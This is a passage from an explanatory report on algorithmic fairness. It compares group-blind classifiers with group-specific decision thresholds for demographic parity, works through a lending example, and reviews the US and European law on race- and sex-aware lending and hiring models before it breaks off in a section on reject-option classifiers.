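Such a classifier seems to avoid both disparate treatment and disparate impact. It has treatment parity because it doesn't take group membership as an input, and its training pushes it towards impact parity. It also suits organizations that have the sensitive attribute in their training records but not for the people they later make decisions about. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) gives the example of a group-blind decision tree trained with the reductions approach of Agarwal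 and colleagues.

Leaving the attribute out of training as well does much less to balance outcomes. Features such as postcode or occupation can act as proxies for group membership. *Protecting the Protected Group* (2019) warns that a model can use proxies in ways that leave the disadvantaged group even worse off. A blind classifier trained for parity uses the same proxies to narrow the gap between groups.

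### A threshold for each person

A lender that can't see the group can still estimate it. Let s(x) be the probability that an applicant with features x will repay, and g(x) the probability that the applicant belongs to group A. As before, p_A and p_B are the groups' shares of all applicants. Accepting the applicant changes the gap in acceptance rates, on average, in proportion to

w(x) = g(x)/p_A − (1 − g(x))/p_B

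If the lender puts a price t on disparity, then, as Zeng and colleagues proved, the most accurate blind rule is to accept the applicant when

s(x) > 1/2 + (t/2)·w(x)

Menon and Williamson had earlier reached a rule of the same form, with the threshold α + λ·(g(x) − c), where α is the lender's ordinary threshold, λ is the weight on fairness, and c is the cost in their observer's guessing problem.

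With groups of equal size, the threshold is 1/2 + t·(2g(x) − 1). If t = 0.15, the threshold is 0.59 for an applicant who is 80% likely to belong to group A, 0.41 for one who is 20% likely to, and 0.5 for one who is equally likely to belong to either group. Yang and colleagues turn these thresholds into misclassification costs for training. For the first applicant, the cost of a false positive is 0.59 and the cost of a false negative is 0.41.

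Equality of opportunity requires more information, because the designer must also estimate, for each group, how likely people with the same features are to repay.

If the features completely reveal group membership, g(x) is always 1 or 0, and the thresholds are 0.65 and 0.35, the same as for a lender that sees the group. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) make the general point that if group membership can be computed from the other features, a developer can rewrite any rule that uses it, including one designed to harm a group, so that it is no longer an input.

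The lending example shows what happens when the features give only a partial clue. Suppose that the lender knows whether each applicant lives in the north or the south of a city. At every score, 80% of group A live in the north and 80% of group B in the south. Once the score is known, the district says nothing more about repayment. The most accurate blind rule for exact demographic parity is to lend to southerners with a score of 0.4 and to refuse half of the northerners with a score of 0.7, chosen at random:

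| Score | Accepted from A | Accepted from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 |
| 0.7 | 18 of 30 | 18 of 20 |
| 0.4 | 4 of 20 | 24 of 30 |
| 0.2 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 40 |
| Acceptance rate | 52% | 52% |

This rule makes 62.2 expected errors, compared with 57 for group-specific thresholds and 51 with no fairness requirement. It denies loans to two members of group B, despite their scores of 0.7, because they live where most of group A lives. Four members of group A with a score of 0.4 get loans because they live in the south.

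If the lender had only the scores and not the district, it would do much worse. Its most accurate way to reach parity would be to lend to everyone with a score of 0.7 or 0.4 and refuse everyone with a score of 0.9, because 0.9 is the score most typical of group A. The lender would then make 93 errors, barely fewer than the 97 it would make by lending to everyone. Lipton and colleagues point out that blind methods therefore give developers a reason to add features that predict the group, even if those features don't help predict repayment.

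### Why group thresholds are at least as accurate

Lipton and colleagues proved that if a blind rule and a pair of group-specific thresholds accept the same share of each group, the thresholds are at least as accurate. The proof works by exchanging applicants. Within a group, both rules accept the same number of people, so each person whom only the blind rule accepts can be paired with someone whom only the threshold accepts. The threshold always takes the people in the group who are most likely to repay, so the second person in each pair is at least as likely to repay as the first. For each group,

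gain in accuracy = 2·(p₁ − p₂)·m

where p₁ is the average repayment probability of those whom only the threshold accepts, p₂ is the average for those whom only the blind rule accepts, and m is the share of the group in each of these sets.

In the example, thresholds that accept 52% of each group replace four accepted people from group A and two from group B. Each replacement swaps someone who scores 0.4 for someone who scores 0.7 and reduces expected errors by 0.6, so the total falls from 62.2 to 58.6. A lender that could also choose the acceptance rate would accept 60% of each group and reduce expected errors by another 1.6.

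The theorem still holds if the lender must keep accepting everyone in the disadvantaged group whom it would have accepted without a fairness requirement. This condition only limits how high that group's threshold can be.

Ignoring group membership also reduces accuracy when the same feature predicts different outcomes in different groups, as in the earlier example of frequent job changes. *Protecting the Protected Group* shows that a lender who can't use group membership may find lending so risky that both groups and the lender are worse off. *To Split or Not to Split* (2020) shows that, in theory, separate classifiers serve the worse-off group at least as well as a shared one, since each group could keep the shared classifier.

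Zafar, Valera and colleagues, in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification*, use a fictitious set of 300 men and 300 women to illustrate how much accuracy can be lost when a classifier doesn't use group membership. One feature is highly predictive for the women and another for the men. The best shared classifier is 83% accurate but rejects every man. Requiring it to accept men and women at equal rates lowers its accuracy to 72%. Separate classifiers for men and women make no errors, but they accept 33% of the men and 67% of the women. Equalizing those rates would take 100 wrong decisions, still leaving 83% of decisions correct.

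### Hair length, admissions and public datasets

Lipton and colleagues tested an earlier blind method by Zafar and colleagues, which limits the correlation between the protected attribute and the classifier's output. They began with a simulation of 2,000 job candidates, using 70% for training and the rest for testing. Past hiring depended only on work experience, which averaged 11 years for men and 5 for women. Women also had longer hair. (The formulas in the paper give longer hair to the more experienced group, which contradicts both the text and the plot.)

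The blind method brought the hiring rates close to parity by favouring long hair. It rejected several women with more than 12 years of experience because their hair was short, although a candidate with 12 years had about a 99% chance of being hired under the old practice. It also hired some long-haired men with too little experience. No sensible employer would include hair length in a hiring model, but a blind method can do the same with any feature that differs between the groups.

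The next experiment used records of about 9,000 applicants to a computer science master's programme at a large US university. Men and women had almost the same admission rates, so Lipton and colleagues created a bias by changing a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections. The other features were weak predictors of gender. A model trained on them to predict gender ranked a random woman as more likely to be female than a random man only 59% of the time.

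Compared with ordinary training, the blind method moved 43 applicants in the test data from acceptance to rejection. Five of them were women, who were rejected by a correction intended to help women because their other features resembled those of men.

Ordinary training produced a ratio of acceptance rates between groups of 71.4%. The blind method raised the ratio to 77.6%, and group-specific thresholds raised it slightly higher, to 78.3%, with the same accuracy. The blind method could not raise the ratio any further, but thresholds could bring it close to 100% while reducing accuracy by less than one percentage point.

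Lipton and colleagues then compared the methods on five public datasets. The protected attribute was gender in Income and Credit and marital status in the others. Each ratio below compares the two groups' shares of positive predictions, and the thresholds were set to match the blind method's accuracy:

| Dataset | Ratio, ordinary training | Ratio, blind method | Ratio, group thresholds | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, blind method |
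|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 31% | 29% | 52.9% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Marketing | 82% | 102% | 100.3% | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Credit | 88% | 85% | 100.0% | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Employee attrition | 65% | 69% | 100.4% | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Customer attrition | 49% | 84% | 100.2% | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Group thresholds came closer to parity on every dataset, although on Marketing both methods practically reached it. However, these results overstate the disadvantage of blindness, because part of the difference comes from the particular program used. On Income, the blind method left the ratio slightly lower than ordinary training did, and on Credit it lowered both the ratio and the accuracy. A method that found the best possible blind rule would do neither, since it could always fall back on the ordinary classifier. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that the program only approximates its objective and often can't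 reach parity. Also, in three of the datasets a positive prediction means that someone will default or leave, so the ratio doesn't compare favourable decisions.

### Testing the argument

The theorem covers only limits on the difference or ratio of acceptance rates, and Lipton and colleagues say it doesn't directly apply to equality of opportunity. But a lender that knows each applicant's group can ignore it, so under any criterion its best rule is at least as accurate as the best blind rule. Zeng and colleagues proved that this best rule uses a threshold for each group even under equalized odds, if the lender tolerates some disparity and scores vary continuously.

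A more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes the true probabilities are known. With real data, a badly estimated group threshold could do worse than a well-trained blind classifier. But blind rules also have estimation errors, because they depend on estimates of both repayment and group membership. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, the gap between the blind and group-aware versions of each fairness method was larger on COMPAS than on Adult, which they think is because COMPAS is smaller.

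*When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes* (2023) cites research showing that inferred demographic data can be noisy enough to void a fair model's guarantees. The optimal blind rule already allows for uncertainty about each person's group, provided its probabilities are accurate. If g(x) is 0.6, for example, 60% of such applicants must really belong to group A. The probabilities can be wrong if, for instance, the model learned them in one city and the lender uses them in another.

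Menon and Williamson proposed a simple way to build a blind rule from such probabilities. The developer trains one model to predict repayment and another to predict the group, then combines their predictions in the formula for the threshold. The developer can change the weight on fairness without retraining either model. Menon and Williamson tested this on the German credit data, with being over 25 as the protected attribute. At high levels of required fairness, their method had a lower average of the false positive and false negative rates than the method by Zafar and colleagues. Menon and Williamson's method also avoids the distorted scores that Lipton and colleagues criticize in blind methods that intervene during training.

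The theorem also doesn't show that a trained model infers people's groups. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022) makes this criticism, noting that Lipton and colleagues did not study how hidden use of the attribute arises in practice beyond the hair-length simulation. In the admissions experiment, the applicants who gained places tended to have features typical of women. This suggests the model may have inferred gender, but it doesn't show how the model produced its decisions.

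Later theory has confirmed that the damage to the order within groups is not limited to one program. In *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, Divol and Gaucher (2024) studied blind predictions that have the same distribution in both groups. They proved that if the original predictions differed between the groups, and no one's features reveal their group with certainty, the new predictions can't keep everyone within each group in the original order.

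To see why, suppose they did. Each group's members would then keep their ranks, and each new prediction would correspond to a single original one. People with the same features exist in both groups and receive the same predictions, so this correspondence would be the same in both. The original predictions would therefore have had the same distribution in both groups, which contradicts the assumption.

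The result is less restrictive for accept-or-refuse decisions. Compared with the ordinary classifier, the best blind classifier for exact demographic parity can sometimes only add acceptances or only remove them. If it does both, Divol and Gaucher show that it refuses some people whom the ordinary classifier would have accepted and accepts others from the same group whom the ordinary classifier would have refused. The lender in the example does this in both groups.

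They also found that the best blind rules for different costs can be inconsistent with one another. A lender may refuse an applicant when false positives cost it little but accept the same applicant when they cost it a lot, even though it then accepts fewer people overall. The best group-specific thresholds for exact parity don't have this problem.

### The case for blind methods

The most practical defence of a blind rule is that a lender may have no choice. Divol and Gaucher note that the law may forbid using the protected attribute at decision time, or that the decision-maker may not have it. In either case, the greater accuracy of group-specific thresholds is irrelevant, and a blind rule should be compared with other blind rules.

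A lender can also limit the harm by aiming for less than exact parity. Suppose the lender in the example also lends to the 28 southerners with a score of 0.4 and changes nothing else. It then accepts 64 people from group A and 54 from group B, a ratio of 0.84, which meets the four-fifths mark. The expected number of errors is 56.6, and nobody loses a loan. The lender still treats people with equal scores differently, because it refuses the northerners with a score of 0.4, including six from group B.

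Developers can also exclude features that have no plausible connection with the outcome, such as hair length. This prevents the most arbitrary decisions but leaves the classifier less information about group membership, so achieving parity can reduce accuracy much more. Some proxies also remain, since income and credit history may predict both repayment and group membership.

Another argument for blindness is that no group can complain of facing a different rule. Zafar and colleagues take this argument seriously but think a weaker condition is enough. Under what they call preferred treatment, a decision-maker may use separate classifiers as long as no group would receive more favourable decisions from another group's classifier. Every blind classifier meets this condition, and so do the separate classifiers for men and women in their illustration. The group thresholds in the lending example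 don't, because group B's lower threshold would raise group A's acceptance rate from 60% to 80%. Preferred treatment therefore allows a lender to interpret features differently for each group, but not to lower one group's threshold just to close a gap.

Comparing accuracy can't settle the legal case for blind models. Lipton and colleagues argue that a model that reconstructs the group from other features should be no less suspect than one that takes the group as an input. But they acknowledge that training a blind model resembles designing a fairer test before anyone takes it, which they consider consistent with *Ricci v. DeStefano*. They say the legal status of models that openly use group membership is debated.

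## Is using a different threshold for each group lawful?

A lender that lowers one group's threshold to reduce a disparate impact must know each applicant's race or sex when it decides, and disparate treatment law forbids deciding by race or sex. In the lending example, an applicant with a score of 0.4 gets a loan only if they belong to group B, not group A. Kim's *Race-Aware Algorithms* reports that no court had ruled on such designs by 2022, so the answer depends on statutes and on cases about tests, promotions and university admissions. In the United States, these make group-specific thresholds unlawful or very hard to defend in both employment and credit. Developers have legally safer ways to reduce a disparity, but which methods are safe is disputed.

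### Cutoff scores in employment

Title VII's most specific prohibition is section 703(l), which Congress added in 1991. It forbids employers to adjust the scores of "employment related tests", use different cutoff scores for them or otherwise alter their results on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

*Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (Bent, 2020) describes the history of race norming, a practice Congress wanted to end. In the 1980s the Department of Labor used its General Aptitude Test Battery to refer people to employers. Ranking everyone by raw score would have produced large racial disparities, so the department converted each score into a percentile within the candidate's racial group. A raw score of 300 might put a white candidate at the 45th percentile and a black candidate at the 83rd. Referring everyone above a given percentile selects the same share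 of each group, so race norming achieved demographic parity by using a different raw-score threshold for each group.

Courts have read the ban strictly. In *Dean v. City of Shreveport* (2006), a federal appeals court held that a fire department violated it by separating exam scores by race and sex, and that even a valid affirmative action plan would not excuse this. Physical tests are an exception. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), another appeals court accepted that a fitness test could require 30 push-ups from men and 14 from women if the two standards were equally demanding. That reasoning doesn't justify different thresholds for scores calibrated by group, because a score of 0.4 then means a 40% chance of success in either group.

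Bent argues that a model's score is not a test under section 703(l), because Congress wrote "employment related tests" there but used the broader term "employment practice" for disparate impact, and because the 1991 debates were about ability tests. On this reading, an employer with a valid affirmative action plan could require a grade average of 3.0 from white applicants and 2.75 from minority applicants. Kim also thinks a model might fall outside section 703(l) if it relies on historical data, such as a résumé, rather than on answers to set tasks.

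The textual argument is reasonable, but it would not protect a model that scores a coding exercise or an online assessment. A court could also reply that group-specific thresholds do what Congress meant to stop. An employer that escapes section 703(l) still faces Title VII's general ban on disparate treatment, which applies even if race is only one motivating factor. The statute expressly rules out business necessity as a defence to intentional discrimination, so the employer would have to rely on affirmative action.

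### Ricci, Ames and the affirmative action defence

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) leaves employers little room to justify group thresholds as a way of avoiding disparate impact liability. New Haven gave 118 firefighters exams for promotion to lieutenant and captain. Black candidates passed at about half the rate of white candidates, and none ranked high enough for the vacancies then open. The city discarded the results. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that this was disparate treatment, and that an employer may take such a race-based step only if it has a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

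The low pass rates alone did not meet that standard. New Haven also needed strong evidence that the exams were not job-related or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with a smaller impact. By the same reasoning, a model that accepts 60% of one group and 30% of another fails the four-fifths rule, but that failure alone doesn't justify group thresholds. An employer with strong evidence against its model could usually repair or replace it, so separate thresholds are hard to defend as necessary.

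*Ricci* is more permissive about test design. The Court said that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. But it warned that changing the weights of the written and oral parts after seeing the results could have violated section 703(l). Kim notes that the firefighters had spent months preparing for an exam the city had announced. Most models score existing records, so changing a model for future applicants doesn't upset comparable expectations.

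In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Title VII requires no more of majority-group plaintiffs than of others. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, had lost a promotion to a lesbian colleague and was then demoted in favour of a gay man. The lower courts rejected her claim because she had not shown "background circumstances" suggesting that her employer discriminated against the majority. After *Ames*, an applicant from group A who challenges a higher threshold does not have to show such circumstances, and the employer's own code would be direct evidence that group membership mattered. The Court did not decide whether an affirmative action plan can still justify different thresholds.

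The Supreme Court accepted voluntary affirmative action under Title VII in *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987). Under these cases, a plan must respond to a manifest imbalance in traditionally segregated jobs, avoid unnecessarily harming other workers' interests, and aim to attain a balanced workforce rather than maintain one. Bent proposes relaxing the first condition so that an employer could act on evidence that its unadjusted model would produce a disparity large enough to start a disparate impact claim.

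Bent's proposal has lost some of its support because the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has rescinded the affirmative action guidelines on which it partly relied. *Weber* and *Johnson* remain precedents, but a demographic parity constraint that keeps the groups' selection rates balanced indefinitely fits them badly. Bent himself thinks a strict parity rule might need an express time limit.

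### Equal protection after SFFA

Public employers must also comply with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. When a government classifies people by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored way of pursuing it. Courts apply a somewhat less demanding test to classifications by sex. Remedying the government body's own past discrimination can be a compelling interest, but remedying discrimination in society at large is not.

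In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (SFFA, 2023), the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The majority held that the universities' goals were too vague for courts to measure, that race counted against some applicants in a competition for limited places, and that the programmes relied on stereotypes and had no end point. Harvard is private, but it was subject to Title VI because it accepted federal money.

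The holding concerns admissions and does not directly govern private employers under Title VII or lenders under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), but it weakens earlier defences of race-aware models. Bent had compared a model that uses race as one factor among many to the law school admissions policy the Court upheld in *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003), but that comparison now offers little support. Xiang and Ho (2020), in *From Affirmative Action to Affirmative Algorithms*, had warned that the Court might come to treat any policy that accounts for race as inherently discriminatory.

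Under SFFA, universities may still consider what applicants write about how race has affected their own lives, if they treat each applicant as an individual. A group threshold doesn't qualify for this exception because it gives everyone in group B the same adjustment, whatever their experience. A numerical target would be measurable, but the Court has long treated racial balancing for its own sake as unconstitutional.

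### Credit and special purpose programmes

Lenders have even less freedom than employers to set a different threshold for each group. The official commentary in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) allows credit scoring systems to use age as a variable under certain conditions, but no other prohibited basis. Leaving race out of the score and using it only to set the threshold would probably still violate ECOA, which forbids discrimination in "any aspect of a credit transaction".

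The main exception is the special purpose credit programme. ECOA lets a for-profit lender restrict such a programme to a particular class of people to meet special social needs, if it follows standards set by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Until July 2026 the lender could define the class by race or sex. It needed a written plan and had to show that, under its customary standards, it would probably refuse these people or offer them worse terms. This was the closest American credit law came to permitting a lower threshold for one group. In the lending example, a bank could have created a programme for the 30 people in group B with a score of 0.4.

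The 2026 rule bars for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex as eligibility criteria. They may still use religion, marital status, age or income from public assistance, but must provide evidence for each borrower that this characteristic would prevent the borrower from receiving the credit without the programme. The 30 people in group B would fail this requirement even if the groups were defined by marital status, because the ordinary threshold excludes them based on their scores.

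The CFPB reasons that a programme restricted by race discriminates against everyone outside it. It also sees no need for a programme to overcome refusals based on race, because the law already forbids them. Consumer groups replied that no lender would set up a programme if it had to declare that it would otherwise break the law, and that Congress created the exception because a ban on discrimination would not be enough to undo its effects. The CFPB's argument works only if these programmes exist to correct unlawful refusals by the same lender. A borrower can also fail an ordinary credit standard because of poverty or a thin credit history that past discrimination helped to cause, and the statutory phrase "special social needs" seems broad enough to cover that.

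NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* concludes that the rule practically eliminates these programmes for for-profit lenders. Rouzer reports that the Massachusetts lawsuit against the rule challenges these restrictions too. The CFPB has also withdrawn its 2020 guidance on setting up such programmes, according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*.

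The new ban does not apply to programmes that nonprofits run on their own for their members or for economically disadvantaged people, or to credit assistance that a law expressly authorizes for disadvantaged people. The CFPB confirms that lenders may still target particular places or income levels if people of every race and sex can apply and the criteria are not proxies for race or sex.

Even if a court struck down the rule, race-based programmes would still face legal risk. Section 1981, a civil rights statute from 1866, forbids racial discrimination in private contracts. In 2024 a federal appeals court relied on it to halt a venture fund's grant contest for businesses owned by black women.

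### The debate over algorithmic affirmative action

Scholars disagree about where unlawful use of race begins. Kim reports that Harned and Wallach, and separately Cofone, treat using race to train a model as permissible but assume that using it to decide about an applicant is disparate treatment. This distinction is convenient for developers because anyone can check whether race is an input.

Kim thinks the legality of using race should not depend only on whether it is used in training or at decision time. A developer who used race in training to find proxies for excluding black applicants would clearly break the law. She also argues that some models should be lawful even though they use race at decision time. Suppose unstable housing predicts reoffending much better among white defendants than among black defendants. Letting the model weight housing differently by race would improve accuracy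 without setting a fixed share of favourable decisions for each group.

Deborah Hellman, a law professor whose work Kim cites, likewise argues that the law disfavors racial classifications but does not always forbid them. She thinks it is an overstatement to say that algorithms may never use protected attributes.

The argument is strongest in criminal justice and medicine, where the decision-maker wants an accurate estimate of risk and is not distributing a fixed number of jobs. It is weaker in employment. In *Manhart*, the pension case, women did live longer on average, but the Supreme Court still forbade the employer to charge them more. Bent's article opens with a similar problem, in which a city finds that a written exam predicts performance well for white firefighters and a field test does so for nonwhite ones. The city wants to weight the two parts differently by race. Bent concludes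 that section 703(l) forbids this even though it would be more accurate.

The scholars also disagree about causation. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court described a test for whether an attribute caused a decision, which is to change one thing at a time and see whether the outcome changes. With group thresholds, an applicant with a score of 0.4 would be refused a loan in group A but given one in group B, so under this test the applicant's group caused the decision.

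Kim considers this the wrong comparison for algorithms. She would ask what would have happened if the designer had not taken race into account. That is often impossible to say, because developers could have built many equally good models that treat the same applicant differently. Bent thinks one could simply run the model with and without the fairness constraint.

In the lending example, these approaches lead to different results. Lowering group B's threshold from 0.5 to 1/3 doesn't change any decision about group A, so a refused applicant from group A would have been refused without the change. Under Kim's approach, that applicant might struggle to show that the designer's choice caused the refusal. A court would probably still find discrimination, because the lender offers group B a benefit that it withholds from equally qualified people in group A. If the lender had a limited number of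 loans, the extra acceptances in group B would also displace applicants from group A, and both approaches would support a discrimination claim by those applicants.

Bent, and Ho and Xiang (2020) in *Affirmative Algorithms*, assume that race-aware methods need a special justification. Ho and Xiang argue that the university cases are a poor source for one, since even before SFFA they required individual consideration and barred numerical weights for race. They rely instead on government contracting cases, which allow explicit, quantitative remedies for discrimination by the body concerned. According to a summary of the paper, the adjustment must then match the body's own responsibility for past discrimination.

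This would change how a designer chooses t, the penalty on disparity. Take the version of the example in which ten members of group B score 0.48, ten score 0.40 and ten score 0.32. Suppose a public lender has evidence that its own past discrimination explains 10 points of the 30-point gap in acceptance rates. It could lower group B's threshold enough to accept the ten people who score 0.48, but not enough to reach parity. This approach gives the adjustment a principled limit, but few organizations have records good enough to calculate it, and a private lender would still need an exception to ECOA.

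Kim objects to defending every race-aware method as affirmative action, because that makes even repairing biased data look like a preference that needs to be justified. Yet she agrees that selecting a fixed share of each racial group, or transforming scores by race to equalize acceptance rates, probably violates the law. She also allows that Ho and Xiang may be right about different loan cutoffs for black and white applicants. Much of the debate therefore concerns other uses of race. Bent offers the main defence of group-specific thresholds for demographic parity, and it depends on a court accepting both his narrow definition of a test and his broad version of *Weber*.

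### One model, three designs

Suppose a company has a model that scores applicants for jobs or loans, and an ordinary threshold of 0.5 accepts 60% of group A and 30% of group B. The groups are defined by race. The company could narrow the gap in three ways:

| Design | Employment | Consumer credit |
|---|---|---|
| Group-specific costs at decision time | Unlawful if the score is a test, otherwise very hard to defend | Unlawful for for-profit lenders |
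| Group-specific costs in training only | Unsettled, with serious risk if the target is parity | Unsettled, with serious risk under the 2026 rule |
| Choosing among group-blind models | Probably lawful if done before applicants are scored | Probably lawful, though the motive could attract a challenge |

If a company uses different misclassification costs for each racial group when it makes decisions, the groups face different thresholds, such as 0.65 and 0.35, and two applicants with the same score can get different outcomes because of their race. Describing the difference as one of costs rather than thresholds wouldn't help the company, because a court would look at how the rule treats applicants.

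Using group-specific costs only during training produces a group-blind classifier, which has treatment parity but may still involve disparate treatment. Under *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a discriminatory purpose means choosing a policy because of its effects on a group, not merely in spite of them. A developer who adjusts a model's weights until two racial groups have equal acceptance rates chooses those weights because of their racial effect, and the training code would be a record of that choice.

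Bent points out, however, that the Supreme Court has tolerated neutral rules with race-conscious aims. Texas admitted students from the top tenth of every high school to its state university, partly to increase diversity, and no justice questioned that part of the plan. He therefore suggests "algorithmic affirmative action by proxy", in which a developer withholds race from the model but uses known proxies for it, such as neighbourhood, to reduce disparities.

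In credit, the 2026 rule directly addresses this method. Its commentary treats neutral criteria as unlawful when a lender designs or applies them as proxies, intending "advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on protected characteristics. The earlier blind rule that favoured southerners over northerners would be easy to challenge, because the district was useful only as a clue to group membership.

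Kim suggests that courts should look at the developer's reasons. A model is harder to defend the more it seems designed to produce proportional outcomes regardless of other considerations. It is easier to defend if the developer can explain each change, for example by showing that a feature was unreliable or recorded past discrimination. A developer who relied on an automated search for parity usually can't give such reasons.

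Choosing among blind models is safest when the alternatives are good models in their own right. The employer might drop supervisors' ratings after finding that supervisors rate black workers lower than other equally productive workers. It might also reconsider what the model predicts. Kim cites a study of a health-care algorithm that used medical spending as a stand-in for need. Black patients received less care than equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Predicting chronic conditions instead greatly reduced the disparity, and the model remained similarly predictive. After such changes, the same rule applies to everyone, and no one has a right to benefit from a worse measurement.

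*Ricci*'s passage on test design supports such choices, and disparate impact law can require them, since an employer may be liable for refusing a less discriminatory alternative. The federal government currently takes the opposing view that a neutral choice becomes intentional discrimination if its aim is to change the racial balance. Appeals courts have not generally accepted that theory. In 2023, one upheld a Virginia high school's neutral admissions policy despite opponents' argument that the school board had wanted a different racial mix, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

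### Searching for less discriminatory models

In lending, choosing among models has become a routine part of compliance, usually called a search for less discriminatory alternatives. A developer trains many versions of a credit model, varying the inputs, settings or training sample, and compares their accuracy and approval rates by group. Alternatives usually exist because many models fit the same data about equally well. Kim cites research showing that removing one person from the training data can change the decision about somebody else, even when no one is trying to reduce bias.

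Methods described as a search for alternatives can carry different legal risks. Some developers train models only for accuracy, then use group data to compare them. Others add a penalty for disparity to the training objective, which is another way to build group-specific costs into training. A lender that says it merely searched for alternatives may have used either method, and a court would need to know which.

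Searching many models for the smallest gap between groups can also make the improvement look larger than it is. Suppose a lender trains 50 models that all have a true gap of 30 points in acceptance rates, and tests each on a different sample of 1,000 applicants from each group. By chance, the smallest measured gap would be about 25 points. Testing all the models on the same sample reduces this error but doesn't remove it, so the lender should check its final choice on new records.

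The hardest disagreement is over how much accuracy an alternative may lose. Upstart, an online lending company, agreed in 2020 to let a civil rights law firm monitor its model for fair lending problems. When the monitorship ended in 2024, the two sides still disagreed about how well an alternative must perform to count as viable. Without an agreed standard, a lender can reject almost any alternative over a small loss of accuracy, and a critic can dismiss that loss as noise.

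Federal pressure to search for less discriminatory models has since weakened. In January 2025 the CFPB's examiners reported that automated tools had found promising alternatives to some credit card lenders' models. In April 2026 the bureau dropped disparate impact from its ECOA rules. During that rulemaking, lenders and others asked it to confirm that they could still estimate applicants' demographics and study the effects of their policies. The CFPB declined to do so, saying that such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that the bureau had no authority over other laws. Lenders may still need to search because of the Fair Housing Act or state law, but they have no federal assurance that acting on the results is legally safe.

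### Positive action in Europe

European law similarly prohibits setting different thresholds by race or sex as direct discrimination, unless it qualifies as positive action, a measure to prevent or compensate for a group's disadvantages. EU directives allow member states to adopt such measures, so an employer or lender also needs a basis in national law.

The EU's Court of Justice has set narrow limits on preferences for women in employment. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a Bremen rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men wherever women were underrepresented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference because the employer also had to consider each man's individual circumstances. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected as disproportionate a Swedish rule that preferred a sufficiently qualified candidate of the underrepresented sex to a better qualified candidate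 of the other sex, unless the difference in merit was very large.

Group-specific thresholds resemble the Swedish rule. With thresholds of 0.65 for group A and 0.35 for group B, an employer would refuse someone from group A with a score of 0.6 and accept someone from group B with 0.4, without looking at either person's circumstances. A preference limited to people with practically equal scores would be more likely to be lawful, provided a person then considered each case.

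Britain's Equality Act 2010 has a similar tie-break for recruitment and promotion. An employer may prefer a candidate from a disadvantaged or underrepresented group who is as qualified as the alternative, if this is proportionate and the employer has no general policy of favouring the group. Cheshire Police treated all 127 candidates who had passed its interviews as equally qualified, then preferred those from underrepresented groups. An employment tribunal ruled against the force in 2019 because the candidates were not equally qualified. An employer that treats every score above 0.35 as equivalent would have the same problem.

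Outside recruitment and promotion, the British test is more flexible. An organization may take proportionate steps to reduce a group's disadvantage, meet its particular needs or increase its participation. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court relied partly on this rule when it allowed a charity to reserve its housing for Orthodox Jews. A lender might use the rule to support a targeted programme, but a formula that equalizes acceptance rates would not be enough to justify one. The lender would need evidence of the disadvantage and a reason why less drastic measures would not work.

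### Sensitive data under the EU AI Act

Developers in Europe also need permission to use the data. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts the processing of information about ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, which can prevent a company from even measuring a disparity. The regulation does not give data about sex and age this special protection.

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive personal data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Most systems used for hiring or assessing people's creditworthiness are high-risk. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not work. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data, not share it with other organizations, and delete it once the provider has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

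These conditions suit a developer who audits a model, compares alternatives or sets costs in training. They fit group-specific thresholds badly, because a lender would need the protected attribute of every new applicant for as long as it used the model. Article 10(5) also concerns only data processing, so a lender that complies with it can still commit direct discrimination in its decisions.

The obligations for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them and extending the permission to use sensitive data to other AI systems and to organizations that use AI systems without building them. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date for uses such as hiring and credit to 2 December 2027 and to keep the requirement that the use of sensitive data be strictly necessary.

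## How does this compare with classifiers that abstain?

An abstaining classifier, also called a selective classifier, decides the cases it is confident about and passes on the rest, usually to a person. A lender could use one to decide the clear cases by a common standard and leave the borderline ones to loan officers. Engineers call this a reject option, where "reject" means declining to predict, not refusing a loan. A fairness method from 2012 has the same name but always reaches a decision.

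### The 2012 reject option

Kamiran, Karim and Zhang introduced the method in 2012, and *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control* (Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues, 2018) extended it. The designer chooses a number θ between 0.5 and 1, and scores between 1 − θ and θ count as uncertain. Within this band, the method accepts everyone from the disadvantaged group and refuses everyone from the favoured group. Outside the band, the ordinary threshold of 0.5 applies.

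This amounts to a threshold of 1 − θ for the disadvantaged group and θ for the favoured group. Kamiran and colleagues show that the following costs have the same effect:

| | Cost of a false positive | Cost of a false negative |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged group | 1 | θ/(1 − θ) |
| Favoured group | θ/(1 − θ) | 1 |

Putting these costs into the usual formula, c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN), gives

disadvantaged group: 1 / [1 + θ/(1 − θ)] = 1 − θ

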